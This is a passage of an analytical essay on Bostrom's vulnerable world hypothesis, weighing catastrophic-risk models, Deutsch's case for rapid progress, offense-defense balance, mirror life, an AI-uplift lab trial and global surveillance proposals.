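In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, John Sotos applied this kind of reasoning to technological civilizations in general. His model has two parameters, one for how lethal a civilization's biotechnology is to its population and one for its psychology and society. They correspond roughly to the number of actors who could end the civilization and the probability that each of them does so each year. Sotos shows that the civilization's lifetime is less than 1 divided by the product of the two. With 200 actors and a yearly probability of 0.1 per cent, for example, the product is 0.2, so the lifetime is less than five years.

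Sotos used data from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to set the biotechnology parameter. In the model, human civilization has a median survival time of decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about people's psychology. Because the model's yearly risk is constant, the number of surviving civilizations halves in each median survival time, so after 80 of these periods only about one in 2⁸⁰, or one in 10²⁴, is left.

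Sotos offers this as a solution to the *Fermi paradox*, the puzzle that the galaxy ought to contain other civilizations but shows no sign of them. *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) had already proposed a similar solution, in which every species that reaches the space age almost immediately decodes its own genetics, and some individual then designs a pathogen that kills everyone.

Our failure to detect other civilizations in the galaxy is weak evidence for either account, because it has many other possible explanations, such as life being rare. Publications are evidence of how biotechnology is growing, but not of how many people could end civilization with it. Sotos's most pessimistic result depends on the risk staying constant, which rules out the learning that fallibilists rely on. If a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent halved every century, civilization would have about an 82 per cent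 chance of surviving indefinitely.

### Why fewer fanatics might not help much

Bostrom thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people who want to destroy everything, might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. If an invention let an average person kill at least a million people, he considers it roughly as likely that the person could kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed for devastation is therefore uncertain by several powers of ten, so halving the number available would rarely bring it below the number needed.

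Suppose the residual contains 10,000 people who would all attack if they could, and that the number of attackers needed to destroy civilization is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, between 100 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 10,000. Removing 5,000 people saves civilization only if the number needed lies between 5,000 and 10,000. That interval covers about 7.5 per cent of the range on a logarithmic scale, so the risk falls by about that much.

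The many-actors formula gives a different result, since halving the number of actors from 200 to 100 almost halves the yearly risk, from 18 to 9.5 per cent. The formula assumes that one act is enough and that each actor very rarely commits it, so every actor removed makes a terminal act less likely. The example assumes that there are plenty of willing attackers and that only the number needed is uncertain. Better motives and closer screening therefore help most while few people have the power to act. Bostrom accepts this for the first years of a biological weapon that only specialists in certain laboratories could make, and he thinks a more peaceful outlook in even a few powerful states could help a great deal against Type-2a vulnerabilities.

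### The unilateralist's curse

Disaster can happen even when everyone means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want the common good and can each go ahead with a project alone. Each member estimates whether the project would do more good than harm. The estimates differ, and the project goes ahead if even one is favourable. Under this *unilateralist's curse*, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and if the project is harmful, that member has misjudged it most badly.

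In the model, the project has a true value of −1, and each person's estimate has a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would mistakenly approve the project about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one approves it is about 50 per cent, and with twenty it is about 97 per cent. As the group grows, the highest estimate tends to rise further above the true value, even though the average estimate becomes more accurate.

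"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives an example in which any of the twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead and the whole world gets cooler. In a real case, the grazier Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that they "could do little harm". Many other people could have imported rabbits but had not. Austin's rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

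Correcting this problem does not require a single ruler. Bostrom and colleagues propose several ways to make people in this position less ready to act alone. A majority vote works well because it follows the middle estimate rather than the highest. If the members cannot communicate, each can require the project to look better by a wider margin before going ahead. Under one set of assumptions, a member of a group of four should act only if the project looks at least one standard deviation better than neutral. A group can also agree to wait, as biologists did in 1974 when they paused work on recombinant DNA until a conference the following year had settled guidelines.

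The slogan for deferring to a vote is "comply in action, defy in thought", which is almost exactly how Popper's democrat treats an election. Fallibilists could accept such a rule without giving up their freedom to criticise. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, argues that the unilateralist's curse doesn't afflict every agent, because sufficiently rational ones allow for it. But these remedies work only on people who mean well. The apocalyptic residual would ignore the vote, and so might a government convinced that it knew better.

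A rule that gives everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. If any member can block a good project, the most pessimistic member decides whether it goes ahead. This can happen when a treaty needs every country's signature or when a permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution. A world body that required unanimity could therefore fail to stop a real danger because one member objected, much as twenty independent nations can fail to leave the climate alone because one of them acts.

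Critics object that people who act alone have often done good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another online post, emphasizes a concession in the original paper. Bostrom and colleagues grant that mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed began much of what people now call progress, and that Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to his colleagues. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that if past scholars deferred too much to authority, the curse may have helped by bringing the amount of unilateral action closer to the right level. The historical record is no guide to terminal acts, since nobody would survive to record one that went wrong.

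### How many of these disasters are final

Whether a single defection is fatal depends on how much damage one act can do. Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of the world's population is now about 1.2 billion people. He treats five levels of destruction as about equally likely, and a single attacker passes the threshold only at the highest level, where one attack kills everyone. Reaching the threshold would take two attackers who could each kill a billion people, or a dozen who could each kill a hundred million. If each could kill only a million, it would take about 1,200 attacks, and people would have time to learn a good deal between the first and the last.

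Losing half of world GDP, Bostrom's economic threshold, would not by itself end error correction either. Half of today's world GDP is roughly what the world produced around 2000, when it had plenty of elections, laboratories and newspapers. A sudden fall to that level would be far more disruptive than growing to it was, but these institutions could survive it.

A civilization need not end even if it collapses completely. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) describes simulations of collapse and recovery over a thousand years in ten imagined futures for civilization. In the worst future, civilization was technologically active for about 38 per cent of its lifespan, and in the best it was active throughout. Modest improvements in resilience could completely change the long-term outcome. Because the simulations were designed to model recovery, they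 cannot show that a real civilization would recover, only that collapse is distinct from extinction.

Survivors could face the same danger again. In the worst version of "easy nukes", civil wars continue until nobody can build a bomb. People remember how to make one, though, and Bostrom expects the danger to return as soon as they relearn how to produce glass and electricity. If they never found a defence, civilization might collapse every time it reached that level. No single attack would be terminal, but an endless cycle of collapse would permanently ruin humanity's future, which meets his definition of an existential catastrophe.

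The strict objection to error correction depends on the existential version of the hypothesis, and not all of Bostrom's examples are existential. "Safe first strike" and "worse global warming" are existential only in extreme forms, because both would normally leave many people alive. "Surprising strangelets" is clearly existential, but a single authority might run the experiment too. The strict case for preventing defection therefore rests mainly on weapons that would let a small group kill everyone, and on races in which rivals knowingly accept a small chance of destroying the world for fear of coming second.

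## Whether defences can keep pace with destructive technology

The strict case for preventing defection assumes that a weapon able to kill everyone could be built before anyone had an adequate defence. Deutsch thinks nobody can know this, and that a society that fears such weapons should try to learn faster.

### Prediction and prophecy

Deutsch starts from the logical point that the future depends partly on what people will discover, and nobody can know a discovery before making it. In Joe Walker's interview with him, *Against Bayesianism*, he imagines someone in 1900 forecasting how the world would produce its energy. Physicists had only just discovered radioactivity, so the forecast would have left out nuclear power. If the forecaster had somehow known about it, he might have predicted that people would soon need much less fossil fuel and that the climate would be safe. He would still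 have been wrong, because he could not have foreseen an environmental movement that opposed nuclear power.

Deutsch accepts predictions that follow from a good explanation and calls the rest *prophecy*. Astronomers understand the asteroid belt well enough to calculate the chance that an object from it will hit the Earth in the next thousand years, but he says they cannot do the same for objects from elsewhere in the galaxy. Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years is about one in six. Deutsch likes many of the book's arguments but thinks nobody should use a number like that to set priorities. Presumably he would say the same of any yearly probability put into the many-actors formula.

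In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch refuses to estimate the probability of doom, which he calls "unknowable". He complains that anyone who puts it at even one in a million has already lost the argument, because the other side will reply that the end of civilization is infinitely bad, so even that risk justifies any sacrifice. Pinker, a psychologist, is more favourable to numerical estimates. He cites Philip Tetlock's research, in which people who keep adjusting explicit probabilities forecast better than pundits with big ideas. But Tetlock's forecasters soon find out whether they were right, and nobody can build a record of predicting the end of civilization.

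Deutsch's objection works well against precise estimates but less well against Bostrom, who leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true and gives no probability for it. If future knowledge is unpredictable, nobody can be confident that a defence will arrive in time either. Deutsch accepts this. He told Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*, that there is no guarantee that civilization or the human species will survive, and that knowledge "need only be misused once to end the whole project of humanity." He found both success and failure in stabilising civilization plausible.

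Both men admit they don't know whether defences can keep pace with destructive technology. They disagree about whether this uncertainty is a reason to slow down and look for dangers, or to move faster and develop the means to survive whatever dangers emerge.

### Why Deutsch would draw faster

When Walker also asked Deutsch about the vulnerable world hypothesis, Deutsch said that every white ball drawn from the urn reduces the number of black ones, so the probability calculation implicit in the picture is a mistake. For example, a disease that could have emptied a medieval town may be a minor problem for a city with clean water and antibiotics. Bostrom also says that protective technology can close a vulnerability, so the two disagree about how often this happens. Deutsch called drawing balls more slowly and cautiously "a recipe for totalitarianism" and, even worse, for the destruction of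 civilization. He spoke as though Bostrom recommended this, but Bostrom analyses such measures without giving an overall verdict.

Deutsch puts most faith in fundamental knowledge, because it can protect people from dangers they have not yet thought of. To see how much this could matter, suppose the urn holds ten black balls as well as balls that protect against them, and people draw them all in random order. If each black ball has one specific antidote, each antidote has an even chance of being drawn before its black ball, and the chance that all ten are is 1/2¹⁰, about one in a thousand. With ten antidotes for each black ball, a hundred in all, the chance of always having one in time is (10/11)¹⁰, about 39 per cent. But ten general defences that each work against every black ball give a 50 per cent chance, because people are safe if the first of those twenty balls drawn is a defence.

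This supports fundamental research, but not speed. Drawing faster brings out the same balls in the same order.

Deutsch argues for rapid progress because ignorance is deadly too. He points out that several other human species could create knowledge, since they made campfires, and that all of them are extinct. Every civilization before the present one was also destroyed, and he thinks a little more knowledge of hygiene or irrigation would have saved them. He adds that "not a single civilisation was destroyed through creating too much scientific knowledge."

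That is good evidence that ignorance kills, but earlier civilizations had no technology that could have destroyed them in Bostrom's sense. Only one civilization has had nuclear weapons, and only for about eighty years. Natural risks also seem low enough to give people some time to think. If natural causes had a one in 10,000 chance of ending the human species each year, it would have had about a two in a billion chance of lasting 200,000 years. It has lasted roughly that long, so the annual risk is probably much lower, and a delay of a few decades would add little risk of natural extinction. Delay does more harm if it also postpones cures, or defences against a weapon that somebody is already building.

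Deutsch also argues that only a few people could work on destroying civilization, while a great many could work on countermeasures. He told Pinker that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society. That would be about 80 people alive today, compared with the 8,000 or more implied by Bostrom's figure for people beyond deterrence. But if any one of them could kill everyone, 80 would still be too many. Deutsch concedes that too few people are working on countermeasures, for example against artificially caused pandemics.

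A countermeasure can itself be dangerous. According to Deutsch, Carl Sagan opposed developing technology to deflect asteroids because somebody could use it to steer one towards the Earth. Deutsch, however, wants the technology developed faster.

In *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment*, Deutsch and Rees (2015) publicly debated the role of knowledge. Deutsch attributed all problems to a lack of knowledge. The astrophysicist Martin Rees was also optimistic about technology but pessimistic about politics. In a later talk on the UK Parliament website, Rees said that "misdirected technology could cause a catastrophic setback to civilization."

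Deutsch could reply that knowing how to govern is also knowledge. But some kinds of knowledge could grow much faster than others. Biologists might learn to make a new pathogen decades before governments learn to restrain the people who want to use it.

Deutsch's account of hostile states is close to Bostrom's. He thinks that nuclear weapons in the hands of Enlightenment countries deter others from using biological ones, and that this leaves decades in which to suppress hostile states. Meanwhile, weapons of mass destruction keep getting cheaper. In the dialogue with Pinker that Walker hosted, he said that people would eventually have to spread the Enlightenment to bad actors, "otherwise we're doomed." He too expects the semi-anarchic condition to become fatal if it lasts, but he wants to end it by changing people's motives instead of policing people. Deterrence may hold back governments while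 that happens, but small groups have much less to fear from retaliation because they have no country to lose.

### Antidotes and the time they take

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about technological progress, gives an argument for speed that Deutsch's remarks lack. He supposes that every black ball has at least one antidote. In the simplest urn, with one black ball and one antidote, people who draw one ball at a time have an even chance of drawing the black one first. If they draw both at once, they are safe. On this argument, Bostrom's crowd of scuffling prospectors is a protection, because a black ball and its antidote are more likely to come out together when more people are drawing.

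Tabarrok also considers a black ball that comes out before its antidote but does not kill everyone immediately. The danger then lasts until someone finds the antidote, and faster research shortens the wait. If the chance of disaster is 5 per cent for each year of waiting, the risk is about 40 per cent over ten years and about 23 per cent over five.

He accepts that people can sometimes tell which technologies look dangerous, but doubts that governments would use this knowledge well. Economists have criticised farm subsidies for centuries, and almost every country still pays them. He would leave the choice of research to many separate people because their different decisions hedge against each other's mistakes, which is also the fallibilist argument for pluralism.

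Critics replied that discovering an antidote does not make anyone safe. People may have to deploy it everywhere and keep it working, whereas an attacker may need to use a weapon only once. Suppose the antidote in the last example takes ten years after its discovery to reach everybody, however fast the research goes. Doubling the speed of research then shortens the period of danger only from twenty years to fifteen and lowers the risk from about 64 per cent to 54 per cent.

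The history of smallpox vaccination shows how long it can take to deploy a defence. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, but the World Health Organization did not declare the disease eradicated until 1980. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century alone, when the vaccine was already more than a hundred years old. The final eradication campaign succeeded without a world government, and the United States and the Soviet Union both supported it during the Cold War.

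Scientists were far quicker with COVID-19. Regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after researchers published the virus's genome, and several rival companies and countries had developed vaccines in parallel. The kind of process that Deutsch and Tabarrok favour worked very well in this respect. But at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, and the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic had by then caused about 15 million deaths. Civilization survived because the disease killed only a small share of the people who caught it. A much deadlier disease might also have killed the scientists, factory workers and nurses needed to develop, make and give the vaccines.

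Tabarrok told his critics that he used "antidote" to mean a defence cheap and powerful enough to counter the weapon when the two appear together. On that definition, his argument works only by assuming that such a defence exists for every weapon, which is the point in dispute. He admitted that he could not prove that civilization is compatible with every technology. His argument also fails to address "surprising strangelets", where the experiment that reveals the danger destroys the planet.

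### How the balance changes with investment

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examine whether attackers or defenders gain when both get more money, better tools and more people. They model a ground invasion and a cyberattack that exploits software flaws. In both models, growing investment favours the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high enough, a pattern they call *offensive-then-defensive scaling*.

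A long border shows roughly why. If each side has only a few soldiers, the defenders have to leave gaps, and a larger invading force can do more damage by marching through one. But once the defenders have enough troops to cover the whole border, the invader has no gaps to use.

Suppose a software program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have a probability q of finding any given flaw, independently of each other. Defenders repair every flaw they find, so attackers can use only the flaws that they find and the defenders miss. On average, there are 100q(1 − q) of these. If each side finds 10 per cent of the flaws, attackers have 9 to use. This number rises to 25 if each side finds half, but falls to about one if each side finds 99 per cent.

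This partly supports Deutsch, since the defenders do best when both sides know nearly everything. But people would first have to survive a period in which attackers do better than before. Even when each side finds 99 per cent of the flaws, attackers have an average of one they can use, and the chance that they have at least one is about 63 per cent. At 99.9 per cent, that chance is still about 10 per cent. A balance that is good enough for ordinary crime or war might therefore be inadequate against a weapon that needs only one flaw to end civilization.

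A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, whereas a vaccine needs factories, nurses and people who agree to take it. Nobody knows whether there are few enough ways of making a disease worse for defenders to address them all. But a general defence such as clean indoor air doesn't require them to, because it helps against many airborne diseases that nobody has yet seen.

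### Looking into the urn

If people could identify black balls before drawing them, they might not have to stop research or gamble on an antidote. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, which shows what each invention requires and what it makes possible. Researchers would search the map for dangerous branches, and governments could then decide what to leave alone. He offers this as an addition to the measures Bostrom discusses, and thinks reducing the randomness of invention makes more sense than policing its results.

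Bostrom thinks giving up technology in general looks "exceedingly unpromising". Ćirković replies that repairing a car looks just as unpromising to an owner who knows nothing about its tens of thousands of parts. A good mechanic finds it routine, even without remembering every part, because he knows how groups of parts work together and which ones tend to fail. Ćirković believes technology can always be mapped this way, since engineers develop even a brilliant invention step by step from existing things. He suggests methods that combine expert surveys, patent analysis and simulations while allowing for uncertainty.

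Ćirković anticipates the objection that there are far too many possibilities to map. He replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. Auguste Comte said that nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, and Orville Wright said that no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković concludes that the sceptics bear the burden of proof. But these examples also count against him. Wright knew as much about aeroplanes as anybody alive, yet a map he drew would have left out transatlantic flight. A map drawn in 1900 would also have left out nuclear power. At best, mappers could hope to mark dangers slightly beyond existing knowledge.

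Mappers would also have to keep updating the map. Nielsen points out that a technology's danger depends on everything around it. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines, building laws and fire-resistant materials. Whether a virus causes a pandemic depends on which antibodies people can already make. Mappers would therefore have to judge combinations of technologies and institutions, which vastly outnumber single inventions.

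It is hard to find out whether the world is friendly or vulnerable. Inventing a cheap way to kill everyone would refute the Friendly World Hypothesis, but nobody should run that experiment. Short of that, people can only judge how plausible each view is from what they know about fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons. Nielsen says he implicitly believed in a friendly world for most of his life and wanted scientists to pursue basic research aggressively. He now doubts that they should do so forever, though he wants any replacement to keep most of the benefits of a liberal society.

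Publishing a good map of black balls would also help the people it was meant to stop. Nielsen compares dangerous technologies to demons in folk tales that people can summon by saying their true names, because learning that something is possible is sometimes most of the work of making it. But keeping the map secret would prevent the criticism that fallibilists rely on to find its mistakes.

A map of inventions would leave out any danger that did not come from a single invention. David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), argues that a certain kind of complexity may make civilization steadily more fragile, until ordinary failures combine into a catastrophe. This could happen without anyone drawing a black ball or wanting to do harm. He treats this as a special case of Bostrom's hypothesis.

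The blackout of August 2003 was a small example of failures combining. A software fault had silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room when power lines touched overgrown trees, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. Engineers elsewhere still had power and could work out what had happened. If every country depended on the same few networks, a failure might leave no one able to do that. Inventing more defences could make matters worse by adding systems that can fail. Independent countries with their own spare capacity would help, but competition rewards those that do without it, so they don't always keep it.

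### Aum Shinrikyo

Evidence from biology bears on how close the world is to a weapon that anyone could use. The oldest example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which fits Bostrom's apocalyptic residual about as closely as any real organisation has. It had a lot of money and thousands of followers, some of them trained scientists. In the first half of the 1990s it tried several times to attack people with biological weapons, but as far as anyone knows it killed nobody with them.

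In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax from one of its buildings in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about a foul smell, but the officials who looked into it did not discover the cause. Scientists did not examine a stored sample until years later, when they found that the strain was harmless. In June 1994 the cult released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people, and the police wrongly suspected a local man whose wife was among the injured. In March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The police raided its premises within days and arrested its leader that May.

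Aum's opponents had time to correct their mistakes because its weapons were limited. After the subway attack, all five conditions for error correction held, and the ordinary police of one country broke up the group. But the police had missed the threat for years, and the group's earlier anthrax attack on Tokyo failed without anyone intervening. If that weapon had worked and been contagious, arrests two years later would have come too late.

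This was weak preventive policing, but it does not show that only a world authority could have done better. Neighbours had complained, and a more thorough local investigation might have been enough. Aum was also a closed organisation that had murdered a member who wanted to leave. A fallibilist would expect such a group to be bad at noticing its mistakes, but Aum still learned to make sarin, so defenders cannot rely on that weakness.

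### Novices with AI

Aum's failure suggests that laboratory work is difficult even for people with money and training. Many people worry that AI will remove this obstacle. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biological laboratory tasks in the summer of 2025. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group.

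These percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the difference means very little. By a rough calculation, the margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points either way, so the trial could not rule out that AI had almost doubled the success rate. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, though these differences could also have been due to chance.

The trial is still better evidence than a written test of an AI model's knowledge, because it measured how well people did practical work. It suggests that in mid-2025 a novice with an AI model was far from being a competent biologist. But developers have since replaced those models with much more capable ones, and the trial did not study experts or people with years to practise. Nine of the 153 novices did complete the core sequence, which is not the same as making a weapon, but the best few people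 in a group matter more than the average when one success could be enough.

The result also provides no evidence about defences. If the need for laboratory skill protects the world, that protection lasts only until somebody finds a way around it. Repeated trials could give independent laboratories, governments and critics some warning before that happens, and the trials don't require a central authority.

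### Mirror life

A warning about *mirror life* came much earlier in the development of the technology. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from the same form. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural enemies. If they are right, one escape could be a global disaster, even if nobody intended harm.

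Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, and the scientists thought doing so would take at least another decade. They published a technical report of about 300 pages so that others could check their reasoning. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed it was safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that aim.

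Researchers have since held international meetings about the risks of mirror life, including in Paris in June 2025 and Manchester that September, and philanthropic funders have paid for further discussion and study. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. Scientists still disagree about which research to restrict, because single mirror molecules are not alive and could make useful drugs that the body breaks down slowly. A ban that covered too much of the early research would also prevent the development of these drugs.

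This is the best example so far of people finding a possible black ball and leaving it in the urn. Independent scientists did this by publicly criticising their own field, much as biologists did when they paused work on recombinant DNA in 1974. The case shows that Ćirković's mapping can work on a small scale, at least where specialists already understand the next few steps.

But the scientists had unusually favourable conditions. They had at least ten years, few laboratories could attempt the work, and hardly anybody had much to gain from a complete mirror organism. Their restraint has relied mainly on persuasion, which would not stop a government that wanted a weapon. Deutsch made a similar point to Pinker about research that makes viruses more dangerous to study them. He said there might be an argument for a moratorium in some circumstances, but bad actors would not obey it if they saw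 a military advantage in continuing. And if a small group could make a contagious weapon in a few weeks with ordinary equipment, a warning might be needed before anyone had identified the danger.

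## How global surveillance and a world authority would prevent defection

The scientists who warned about mirror life had at least ten years to prevent it, and hardly anybody wanted it. Bostrom is looking for a general ability that would let a civilization survive any technology it invents, including a weapon that appears without warning and that some people are eager to use.

Bostrom's hypothesis has two conditions, that technology keeps advancing and that the semi-anarchic default condition lasts. People could therefore protect themselves by stopping the advance, changing people's motives, policing individuals far more effectively, or governing states far more effectively. He argues that the first two hold limited promise, which leaves policing and governance.

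### Why milder measures fall short

Giving up technology altogether would mean ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic, and that success would itself be an existential catastrophe because humanity would stagnate permanently. He does favour giving up some lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but would also make bombs easier to build. He also supports *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that defences arrive first or soon afterwards. This is not enough if a defence is much harder to develop than the weapon, or if attackers keep the advantage however far technology advances.

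Changing motives has similar limits. If one person can destroy civilization, the apocalyptic residual has to shrink to zero. If the danger is a profitable habit that ruins everyone, people have to become much less selfish. If most people would give up 1 per cent of their income to avoid doing such harm, a great moral improvement might raise this to 2 per cent. That increase would prevent disaster only if the habit was worth between 1 and 2 per cent of their income. Bostrom is more hopeful about changing the motives of a few powerful states, because "safe first strike" would be much less alarming between countries that got on as well as Finland and Sweden.

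He then considers several narrower measures:

- Secrecy delays the spread of a dangerous idea, but other people can discover it independently. When some scientists tried to keep bird-flu results out of print, the controversy may have drawn more attention to them.
- Control of materials works for enriched uranium. It would not work for the glass, metal and batteries of "easy nukes".
- Deterrence fails against people who accept prison or death as the price.
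- Caution by one laboratory or government achieves little if a careless one follows.

Bostrom shows that none of these measures is a general solution, but that is a demanding standard, and together they might still be adequate against the dangers people actually face. The online post *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* prefers several overlapping defences to one. If an attacker had to pass five independent obstacles that each stopped 80 per cent of attempts, only about one attempt in 3,000 would succeed. Real obstacles are not fully independent, because someone clever enough to pass the first is more likely to pass the second. But the elimination argument is still much stronger against relying on any one of these measures than against using them all together.

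### What policing and governance would each do

Preventive policing mainly addresses Type-1 vulnerabilities, where individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. The state would have to watch people closely enough to intercept anyone who started preparing an attack. Whether it could do this depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether they look different from things people should be free to do. Someone who cultures a pathogen to make a vaccine may do much the same work as someone who wants to release it.

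Policing does little about Type-2a vulnerabilities, because the states doing the policing are the ones with a reason to attack. Bostrom thinks effective global governance would make these vulnerabilities trivial to solve in principle. A world authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, then send inspectors to make sure no state rebuilt them. It could also keep its own arsenal in case one did.

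Global governance also addresses most Type-2b vulnerabilities. Dangerous emissions build up over years, so governments can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. The difficulty is getting every state to take part. Bostrom describes one exception, a "runaway mob" that keeps growing because it kills anyone who refuses to join. If some invention let criminal organisations grow this way, states might need much stronger policing as well. Neither remedy targets Type-0 accidents, which even well-coordinated people might cause.

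Some dangers require both global surveillance and a world authority. Consider a pathogen that could kill billions of people after one release. If 199 countries policed it perfectly and one did not, an attacker could work in that one country and the disease would still reach all the others. Nobody would have to move there to do it, because on Bostrom's figure of one undeterrable person in a million, a country of 80 million people would already have about 80 of them.

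The country might refuse because its constitution protects privacy, and it might otherwise be admirably governed. Bostrom compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, though the country would put the rest of the world at much greater risk. He says it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the necessary safeguards against such a pathogen.

The scheme conflicts most directly with pluralism here, because a state that cannot refuse is not an independent centre of power, at least on this question. Bostrom limits the conflict by specifying which powers his argument supports. The police need to be able to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, and the world authority needs to settle disputes that could otherwise devastate civilization. The authority does not need to control schools or taxes, but it does need to be strong enough to overrule any government, and it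 could use that strength for other purposes. Bostrom adds that the hypothesis does not require a world government. In theory, one superpower would be enough if it were dominant enough to impose a protective scheme on everyone else in an emergency.

### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what very intensive surveillance might look like, Bostrom imagines a modern Panopticon for the whole population. The original was a prison designed by Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century, in which one unseen guard could watch any inmate. In Bostrom's version, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and with cameras that point in several directions. The tag continuously sends encrypted sound and video to remote computers, where AI programs classify what the wearer's hands are doing, which objects are nearby and what else is happening.

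If something looks suspicious, the recording goes to a "patriot monitoring station", a large office complex staffed day and night. A "freedom officer" there watches and listens, and may ask the wearer to explain or to give the camera a better view. The officer can also send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take off their tags only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Encryption would not protect messages, because the cameras would record what people typed and read.

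The system has some protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until an investigator needs them. AI programs and other people watch the officers. In another version, 100 randomly chosen citizens see an anonymized recording, and the authorities receive the full one only if at least ten of them think it needs investigating. Bostrom gave the system Orwellian names on purpose, to remind readers of all the ways it could be used.

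Bostrom calculates that if monitoring one person cost about $140 a year, monitoring everybody would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP, or about $1.1 trillion a year for 8 billion people. The $140 is a level the cost might fall to, not an estimate of what such a system would cost today. The device, the computing and the officers' wages would all have to be covered by 38 cents per person per day. At that price, he thinks the system would plausibly save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and reduce spending on courts and prisons.

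### Building it before the danger is visible

Bostrom doubts that waiting until somebody finds a black ball would leave enough time to respond. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew that a nuclear war could destroy them. They could have greatly reduced the risk by scrapping most of their warheads, and avoiding the nuclear arms race would have saved more than $10 trillion. Yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A worse danger might make governments more willing to cooperate, but it might also give them stronger reasons to cheat.

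Negotiations also take a long time. By the time one reluctant country agrees, another may have changed its mind. In some cases nobody could explain the danger publicly without telling people how to make the weapon.

The Panopticon would have to exist already to stop the first attack, because it would take many years to build and there might be only hours or days of warning. Bostrom imagines a leading laboratory publishing a paper in *Science* and a blogger, hoping for readers, posting a clever way for anybody to turn the result into a weapon of mass destruction.

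Bostrom suggests that governments could in theory build such a surveillance system and leave most of it switched off, but he admits that this would make oppression more likely. He quotes a warning by Julian Sanchez about compulsory cameras in homes that the police could activate only with a warrant. The police might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would still be there if power passed to someone who panicked or meant harm. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", and says that building the system is a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way.

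Better design might reduce the risk. The system could require several independent bodies to agree before anyone used it, and show investigators only what they needed. Some of the methods already exist. For example, *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* describes how police can compare encrypted lists of the phones that were near several crime scenes and learn only which numbers appear on every list. Bostrom also thinks a careful project in a calm period might prevent a more dangerous one that a frightened government would otherwise start in a crisis. But he leaves open how likely such safeguards are to work in practice.

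Another reason a system on standby would be hard to correct is that it would have to work almost perfectly the first time it was needed, and complicated systems seldom do that without a lot of practice. Operators could rehearse with volunteers, but a realistic test would require them to watch everybody.

### Whether it would catch everyone

Bostrom's figure implies that 8,000 people could not be deterred. If all of them tried to attack, a detector that caught 99 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of everyone else would miss 80 attackers and flag about 8 million innocent people. Both error rates are hypothetical, because Bostrom does not estimate any.

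The value of a detector that misses 80 of 8,000 attackers depends on the weapon. If each attacker could kill a million people, the 80 would kill 80 million, roughly as many as died in the Second World War. That would be terrible, but it is about 1 per cent of humanity, and all 8,000 could have killed nearly everyone, so the detector would have saved civilization. But if one attacker could release a disease that killed everybody, missing even one would be too many. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 8,000, the detector could miss only about one attacker in 76,000.

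A slow project is easier to catch because the detector has several chances. If three independent checks each caught 99 per cent of attackers, only one in a million would pass all three, so probably none of the 8,000 would. A team of five would also have to evade detection by five tags instead of one. But someone who knew how to hide from the cameras during one check would probably still know how at the next, so the checks would not be independent.

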